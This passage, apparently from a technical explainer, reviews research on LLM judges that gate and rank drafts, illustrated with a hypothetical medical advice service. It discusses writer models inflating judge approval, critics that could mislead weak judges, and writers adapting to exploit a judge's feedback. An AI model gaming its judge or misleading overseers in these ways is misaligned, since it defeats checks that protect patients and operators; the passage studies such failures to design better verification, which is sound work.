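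A short argument shows why this works. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer without being influenced by the candidate. It can accept a wrong candidate only if it has independently produced the same wrong answer, so

*f* ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on problems where the candidate is wrong).

Zhou put this accuracy at 93%, so the false acceptance rate should be at most 7%. It was lower because two solvers who both get a maths problem wrong usually get different numbers. The judge that was told to recompute had a rate of 71.9%, far above this limit, so it can't have been comparing the candidate with an answer it had worked out independently. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which seeing a candidate first biases the judge's own answer towards it.

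Anchoring may not explain all of the improvement. The ordinary judge had to return a score and explanation in a fixed format, using at most 256 tokens, which left little room to solve the problem. In the Gemma experiment, the model that solved the problems independently had 2,048 tokens and could reason at length. The rule for accepting an answer also changed, from a score chosen by the judge to an exact match. A fairer test would give both judges the same space to reason.

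Asking judges to answer first did so little in the study by Cai and colleagues probably in part because the one sentence added to the prompt still let them give any rating, whatever answer they had reached. The judges also got about half of the visual questions wrong, so even strict matching might have let through many wrong answers.

The limit depends on the judge's knowledge. If the medical service asks whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen, a judge that wrongly believes the answer is yes will accept a draft that makes the same mistake. With only two possible answers, any two wrong answers agree, so the false acceptance rate equals the judge's error rate on the questions the drafts get wrong. That rate may be well above the judge's average, because questions that the drafting model gets wrong may also be hard for the judge.

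A judge that can't solve the task gets worse when it has to commit to its own solution before judging. In the coding experiment with 16 programs, committing first widened the gap between pass rate and true success from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B. It narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-14B did no better than that. These judges sketched an approach rather than giving an answer they could compare with the candidate's, and requiring a full program made little difference.

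Rewarding the writer for matching the judge's independent answer prevented the inflation in all three training runs with Qwen3-4B as the writer and all three with Gemma-3-12B. It did not make the models more accurate. When the judge can reason and is right 93% of the time, while the writer can't reason and is right 20% of the time, a service that needs an answer would do better to send the judge's. Having the judge commit to an answer before seeing the writer's is more useful when both are fairly capable and their agreement is evidence that the answer is right.

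Zhou tested small models on tasks that mostly had a single checkable answer, and left open-ended writing to future work. The medical service could adapt the method by having the judge decide, before seeing any draft, which drugs the patient must avoid and whether a clinician should take over. A program could then compare those decisions with each draft. But two acceptable drafts can recommend different painkillers, so the service would have to choose carefully which points to compare.

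### Adding a critic

Another way to counter a persuasive answer is to show the judge an objection to it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a strong model propose and defend a solution while the same model, acting as a critic, independently decided whether to agree. A weaker model heard both debaters and decided. The paper compared this with consultancy, where the judge hears only the proposer's defence.

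The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often the judge checked the solution for itself when its verdict was right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
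|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The judges in those pairings accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before, so they became better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. Adding a second defender instead of a critic did not close the gap on code, so the objections mattered more than the extra computation.

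Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often summarised the argument instead of checking it. With only five pairings, this explanation is a plausible hypothesis, but a designer can test both conditions on labelled drafts before paying for a critic.

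Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the pairings that benefited, a single critique led to the same verdict as the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The medical service would therefore need only one extra call per draft, asking a capable model for reasons the patient shouldn't follow the advice.

The remaining errors came largely from the critic. Judges that benefited from debate scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, and the critic erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions. Judges also tended to adopt the proposer's framing of the problem on the puzzles, and they took shortcuts on code.

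Operators who trust the critic could use its verdict directly and skip the weaker judge, with about the same accuracy. A separate judge is useful when the critic might be trying to mislead it, but the critics in this study were free to give their honest opinion. The results don't show whether a weak judge would notice when a strong critic argued against a correct answer or defended a dangerous one.

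## Combining a gate with a ranking, and returning nothing

Even with a critic's help, the medical service has to decide what to do with the judge's verdicts. A ranking always returns a draft, even when none is good enough, and a gate doesn't show which of the accepted drafts is best. The service can use both, but it matters which one it applies first.

### Three ways to combine them

In the first design, the judge checks each of the ten drafts, the service discards the rejected ones, and the judge ranks the rest. The service sends the top-ranked draft, or refers the question to a clinician if none passed. In the second design, the judge ranks all ten drafts and the gate then checks only the winner. If the gate rejects it, the service refers the question to a clinician, even if the runner-up was acceptable. In the third design, the service draws drafts in small batches and compares the best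 draft so far with a threshold after each batch. It stops as soon as a draft passes, and refers the question to a clinician if the budget runs out first.

If a system uses the same scores to rank and to gate, the first two designs give identical results, because a draft can reach the threshold only if the top-scored draft does. The designs differ when the gate and the ranking measure different things, such as safety and usefulness. The table shows an invented example with ten drafts. The gate has the same error rates as the service's own gate at thresholds of 7 and 9, and its errors are unrelated to the ranking. Each acceptable draft is six times as likely as each unacceptable one to rank first.

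| Design | Four acceptable: good draft sent | Four acceptable: bad draft sent | Four acceptable: nothing sent | None acceptable: bad draft sent | None acceptable: nothing sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gate at 7, then rank | 94% | 6% | under 0.1% | 89% | 11% |
| Gate at 9, then rank | 91% | 4% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Rank, then gate the winner at 7 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 20% | 80% |
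| Rank, then gate the winner at 9 | 40% | 1% | 59% | 5% | 95% |

Gating first works much better when some drafts are good. When all ten are bad, the gate has ten chances to wrongly accept one. Gating 100 drafts and then ranking them did so badly in the earlier example of a rare harm for the same reason. Gating only the top-ranked draft leaves one chance for this error, but that draft is probably the most convincing of the bad ones, so the gate may accept it more often than is assumed in the table. A service that gates only the top-ranked draft should therefore measure the gate's errors on such drafts.

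Drawing drafts in batches with a fixed threshold doesn't help when every draft is bad, because the service keeps drawing until one passes or the budget runs out.

### Raising the threshold as drafts accumulate

Rho and Lee deal with this by raising the threshold as the number of candidates grows. Their reward model learned from choices that included rejecting every response, so a score of 0 marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. To set the thresholds, they sampled 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and called a prompt hard if significantly fewer than 5% of its responses scored above 0. If *F*(*r*) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score *r* or less, the threshold τ for N candidates solves

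*F*(τ)^N = *F*(0).

The left side is the chance that none of the N responses scores above τ. The best of N responses is therefore no more likely to pass than a single response would be at a threshold of 0. In Rho and Lee's test, the threshold rose from 0.26 with 4 responses to 0.75 with 32.

The equation covers one check, but the method checks after every batch. With L batches of equal size, the chance that a hard prompt fails every check is *F*(0)^(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L). If 10% of responses to hard prompts score above 0, a single check after 32 candidates accepts a response to 10% of those prompts. Two batches of 16 raise that to 15%, and eight batches of 4 raise it to 25%.

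Rho and Lee tested the method with a very small model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for human labellers, and positive text counted as acceptable. The baseline accepted the best of 32 responses if that response scored above 0.

| Method | Bad responses accepted | Precision | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 210 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 94.3% | 65.7% |
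| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 225 | 87.0% | 95.4% |

The rising threshold prevented 147 false acceptances but rejected 474 more good responses. The trade is worthwhile only if accepting a bad response is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Most of the change probably comes from the stricter threshold. Rho and Lee could have shown how much the batches contributed by testing the best of 32 with a threshold of 0.75, but they didn't run that test. With the threshold left at 0, batching cut the average running time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

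The calibration also depends on the reward model's own scores. If the model overrates bad responses to a prompt, more than 5% of them score above 0, and the prompt never enters the hard set. The calibration of the thresholds therefore leaves out the prompts on which the model is most mistaken.

### Limiting what the judge can overrule

A gate can also limit when a judge may replace the system's default answer. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) gave the judge DeepSeek-R1-7B a fixed set of four candidates per question and compared ways of using its preference. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, their rule starts from the most common answer. The judge's preferred answer replaces it only if that answer appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the most common one does not. If neither appears there, the rule can use a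 newly derived answer that does.

The judge can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the documents contain the wrong answer and not the right one. An answer can't replace the most common one without evidence, however high the judge scores it. If scores for clarity and safety were averaged, by contrast, a dangerous draft could still score well by being very clear.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last column comes from a separate test that Zhang and colleagues ran once, after finalizing the rule.

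| Selection rule | GSM8K (500 questions) | HotpotQA (300 questions) | HotpotQA (30 new questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge chooses freely | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Evidence rule | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

These samples are small. On GSM8K, the rule leads the free judge by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 3.0, so the lead could be due to chance. On the 30 new questions, the free judge scored 10 points below the most common answer, a difference of three questions. The rule kept the most common answer on 22 of the 30 and never replaced a correct one, but the most common answer was correct on only six questions, so the rule had few chances to make that mistake.

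Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to limits on what the judge may overrule. That can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where their rule ignores the judge's preference. For arithmetic, the system returns a newly derived and checked answer if it has one and the most common answer otherwise, so the gain comes from an extra attempt at the problem.

The rule also always returns an answer. If none of the answers appears in the documents, the system returns the most common one, and most of its answers to HotpotQA were wrong. The medical service could instead refer such questions to a clinician, but it would need a better test than matching words. A document can mention ibuprofen and warfarin together to warn that the combination is dangerous, and a correct draft may paraphrase the document.

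### A tournament followed by separate verdicts

Ranking can also narrow a large pool of candidates before a more careful check. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), gpt-oss-120b wrote 256 proofs for a problem and compared them in a knockout tournament until 16 remained. The model then judged each remaining proof separately 32 times, and the system returned the one with the highest average verdict.

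The tournament takes 240 comparisons and the second stage takes 512 judgments. Judging all 256 proofs 32 times each would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640. On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the two-stage method picked a correct proof 50% of the time, while the baseline never did. Mahdavi and colleagues tested only this one Olympiad problem, which they chose because it was at the limit of what the model could solve. On problems with a final answer to check, the two-stage method usually matched or beat the tournament alone.

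This design always returns a proof, even if all 256 are wrong. Since the second stage gives each finalist a score, a designer could add a threshold and return nothing if no finalist reaches it. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test that, but another of their results shows how it could fail. They asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two very hard problems, all with critical mistakes. GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong. Taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix this, nor did including a correct solution in the prompt. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but a threshold on the average verdict would still let a wrong proof through if the judge kept making the same mistake about it.

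The wording of the second-stage prompt can also change how strict the gate is. With Qwen3-30B as the judge and a majority of five verdicts, precision on one set of proofs was 18% with a general prompt and 58% with a stricter one. The stricter prompt still accepted 87% of the correct proofs. Grades out of seven selected proofs with higher human grades than yes/no verdicts did, but were not consistently better at finding correct ones. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the grades mainly help find the best incorrect proof, which is useful for a ranking but not for a gate.

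### Screening a judge before it controls a gate

The medical service can test a judge without letting it decide anything. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for systems that improve an AI agent by editing its written instructions. A gate normally uses an answer key to decide whether an edit improves the agent's results. The researchers first had a judge score the agent's answers without seeing the key, while the key still controlled the gate. They measured the area under the judge's ROC curve, comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question. A judge passed if the confidence interval for that area lay above 0.5.

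On factual questions, Claude Sonnet's area was 0.86 across all answers but 0.74 among answers to the same question. As in the hay fever example, the 0.86 figure partly measured whether the judge could recognise an easy question.

Chen and colleagues also derive how well a judge can do if it works only by solving the question and accepting answers that match its own. If the judge is right with probability *c*, there are *k* possible answers, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, then

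area = ½ + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1)).

A judge that is right 60% of the time has an area of 0.60 with two possible answers, 0.73 with four and 0.80 with an unlimited number. When *c* = 1/*k*, the area is 0.5 and the verdicts are no better than guesses. If the judge and the writer tend to make the same mistakes, the area is lower than the formula predicts. The formula doesn't apply to checks that are easier than solving the whole problem, such as checking whether a draft leaves out a required warning.

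A published benchmark score can overstate *c*. Claude Sonnet was right on 84% of the GPQA science questions that it finished within its token limit. When Chen and colleagues counted unfinished questions as wrong, its score fell to 63%.

Judges then controlled the gate in a small pilot. The table shows averages over three runs for factual questions and two for maths.

| Task and gate | Area within questions | Harmful edits accepted | Helpful edits rejected | Agent's final accuracy |
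|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: answer key | – | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Factual: judge that passed | 0.74 | 0% | 44% | 82.5% |
| Factual: judge that failed | 0.62 | 33% | 33% | 84.2% |
| Factual: random gate | – | 33% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Maths: answer key | – | 0% | 0% | 36.3% |
| Maths: judge that failed | 0.43 | 50% | 50% | 23.8% |
| Maths: random gate | – | 25% | 25% | 35.0% |

The judge that passed accepted no harmful edits, while the two that failed accepted 33% and 50% of them. But the judge that passed also rejected 44% of the helpful edits, and the agent did no better with it than with a random gate. The pilot had only two or three runs, so its results are suggestive at best. It also tested edits that affect many later answers, whereas the medical service would accept or reject single drafts.

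The examples in a screening test need to be chosen as carefully as the judge. Mahdavi and colleagues classified proofs by checking only for the word "triangle", which they treated as a sign of an incorrect proof, and a dividing line of dashes, which they treated as a sign of a correct one. This rule was right 65% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often got geometry wrong and the stronger models used dashes to separate sections. To prevent such shortcuts, the service should include in its test good and bad drafts for the same question and from the same writer.

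### Promising an error rate for comparisons

A screening test can rule out a useless judge, but it doesn't show what share of accepted verdicts will be wrong. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) try to set that share in advance by letting a pairwise judge abstain.

For each pair, the judge gives the probability that draft A is better, once in each order. The method averages the two probabilities, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues did, so confident verdicts that conflict when the order changes average to near 50%. The closer the average is to 50%, the more uncertain the verdict. Badshah and colleagues measure this uncertainty with entropy, which ranks verdicts the same way as distance from 50% does.

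The designer then needs comparisons with human labels to find how certain a verdict must be. For a target error rate α, the method chooses the most lenient cut-off at which

(wrong verdicts accepted + 1) / (all verdicts accepted) ≤ α.

If the target error rate is 10% and a cut-off accepts 100 of the labelled verdicts, at most nine of them can be wrong. The limit is nine rather than ten because the rule adds 1 to the number of wrong verdicts, in case the next one is wrong. If no cut-off meets the target, the judge abstains on everything.

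Badshah and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 2,000 human-labelled comparisons without ties. In each set, they used half the comparisons to choose the cut-off and half to test it, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The table shows results for a target of 10%.

| Test set | Judge | Error rate without abstaining | Error rate when abstaining | Comparisons answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
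| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 9.8% | 54.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.9% | 9.9% | 43.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama-3.1-70B | 19.8% | 9.9% | 58.3% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.3% | 9.9% | 59.4% |
| RewardBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 13.4% | 9.9% | 93.5% |

Simply accepting verdicts to which the judge gave a probability above 90% left error rates of 18% to 25% on MT-Bench, so the labels were essential. With a stricter error target of 5%, the two judges in the table answered only 1.8% and 7.2% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

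These error rates are averages over many splits, and a particular set of labels can produce a cut-off whose error rate exceeds the target. More seriously, the mathematical guarantee doesn't hold as stated. The proof assumes that a new comparison is still interchangeable with the labelled ones after the cut-off has been chosen, but the method chooses the cut-off because the labelled verdicts it accepts contain few errors. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time however certain it seems. No cut-off can bring its error rate down to 10%, so it should always abstain. But the ten most certain labelled verdicts will all be right about 28% of the time, which is enough for a cut-off to qualify. When a cut-off does qualify, 12% of the new verdicts it accepts will be wrong. With 1,000 labels and informative probabilities, the excess error is probably small, as the tests suggest, but a designer should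 check the chosen cut-off on a fresh set of labelled comparisons.

Even a valid guarantee would hold only if new comparisons came from the same population as the labelled ones. It would no longer hold if patients began to ask different questions, or if the service changed the judge, the judge's prompt or the model writing the drafts. Later rounds of a tournament are also a different population, because they pair winners with winners. The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, and the tests used judges that answered without reasoning first.

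The promise also covers only which draft is better, so the service would still need a gate to reject the better draft when both are dangerous.

### Promising an error rate when the writer adapts

A writer that sees the judge's feedback can learn within a few attempts what the judge accepts. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) develops a stopping rule for this situation. The rule relies on labelled records of complete past runs in which the same writer adapted to the same judge.

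The method first turns each new draft's score into an evidence score. From the past runs, it estimates how many times likelier a correct draft is than a wrong one to receive that score. Call this ratio *L*. It then compares the new draft with *m* wrong drafts from the same round of past runs:

*E* = (*m* + 1) × *L*(new) / (*L*(new) + *L*₁ + … + *L*ₘ).

Suppose the ratios of 199 wrong drafts add up to 90 and the new draft's ratio is 10. The new draft's evidence score is then 200 × 10/100 = 20. If the new draft is wrong, it belongs to the same group as the other 199, so its evidence score averages at most 1. A wrong draft therefore scores 20 or more at most one time in 20. This holds even if the estimates of *L* are poor, although poor estimates make correct drafts harder to recognise.

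The second part is an error budget. Suppose the service allows up to ten drafts, and the chance of accepting a wrong one must be at most 10%. It can allot 1% to each round and accept a draft only if its evidence score is at least 100. A wrong draft then passes in each round with probability at most 1%, and the ten probabilities add up to at most 10%. Adding them doesn't require the drafts to be independent, so the writer can use every rejection to shape its next attempt. Hegazy and colleagues use a more general rule that can also accept several drafts together on somewhat weaker evidence.

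This budget is often too cautious. Since *E* can't exceed *m* + 1, no single draft could reach 100 without at least 99 wrong drafts from the same round of past runs. The method therefore replays a second set of labelled runs with larger budgets and picks the largest one it can justify. This is difficult because a larger budget doesn't always cause more errors. With a larger budget, the system might accept a correct draft in round two, while with a smaller one it might wait and accept a wrong draft in round nine. Hegazy and colleagues handle this by assigning each run its worst error across a whole group of budgets, and by choosing a budget that would qualify whatever happened in the new run. If no such budget exists, the system accepts nothing.

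In a simulation where the judge gradually began to reward the wrong target, the rule's error rate averaged 8.2%, against a limit of 10%. In a more realistic test, a model spent 30 rounds proposing protein structures that had to contain a given fragment. The structure-prediction model ESMFold scored the proposals, and AlphaFold 3, which takes more compute, provided the labels. After the first round, half of the proposals in each round built on the previous winner. Hegazy and colleagues recorded 300 runs for each of two generators. They tested the rule on each run in turn, using 199 of the others to compute evidence and 100 to set the budget. Permitting a higher error rate led to more accepted designs and more errors. Accepting up to ten designs per run instead of one hardly changed the error rate.

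The test didn't use a language model as a judge, and its labels were much easier to get than a doctor's would be. Each generator needed 9,000 labels, one for the winner of each round. With ten drafts per run, the medical service would need 3,000 labels for the same number of runs.

The limit also applies to all runs, including those that return nothing, which count as free of error. When the rule accepts one draft per run, at most 10% of runs may end with a false acceptance. If only 30% of runs return an answer, the limit still allows a third of those answers to be wrong. A service that wants to limit errors among the answers it sends has to measure their error rate separately.

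The guarantee no longer holds if new runs differ from the recorded ones. The writer may adapt within a run, but if the service trains it on earlier verdicts, as in self-play, the old records no longer reflect how it behaves. New kinds of question or a new judge have the same effect. And because the guarantee is an average over all runs, a service could stay within a 5% limit even if every answer it accepts about warfarin is wrong, as long as such answers are rare.
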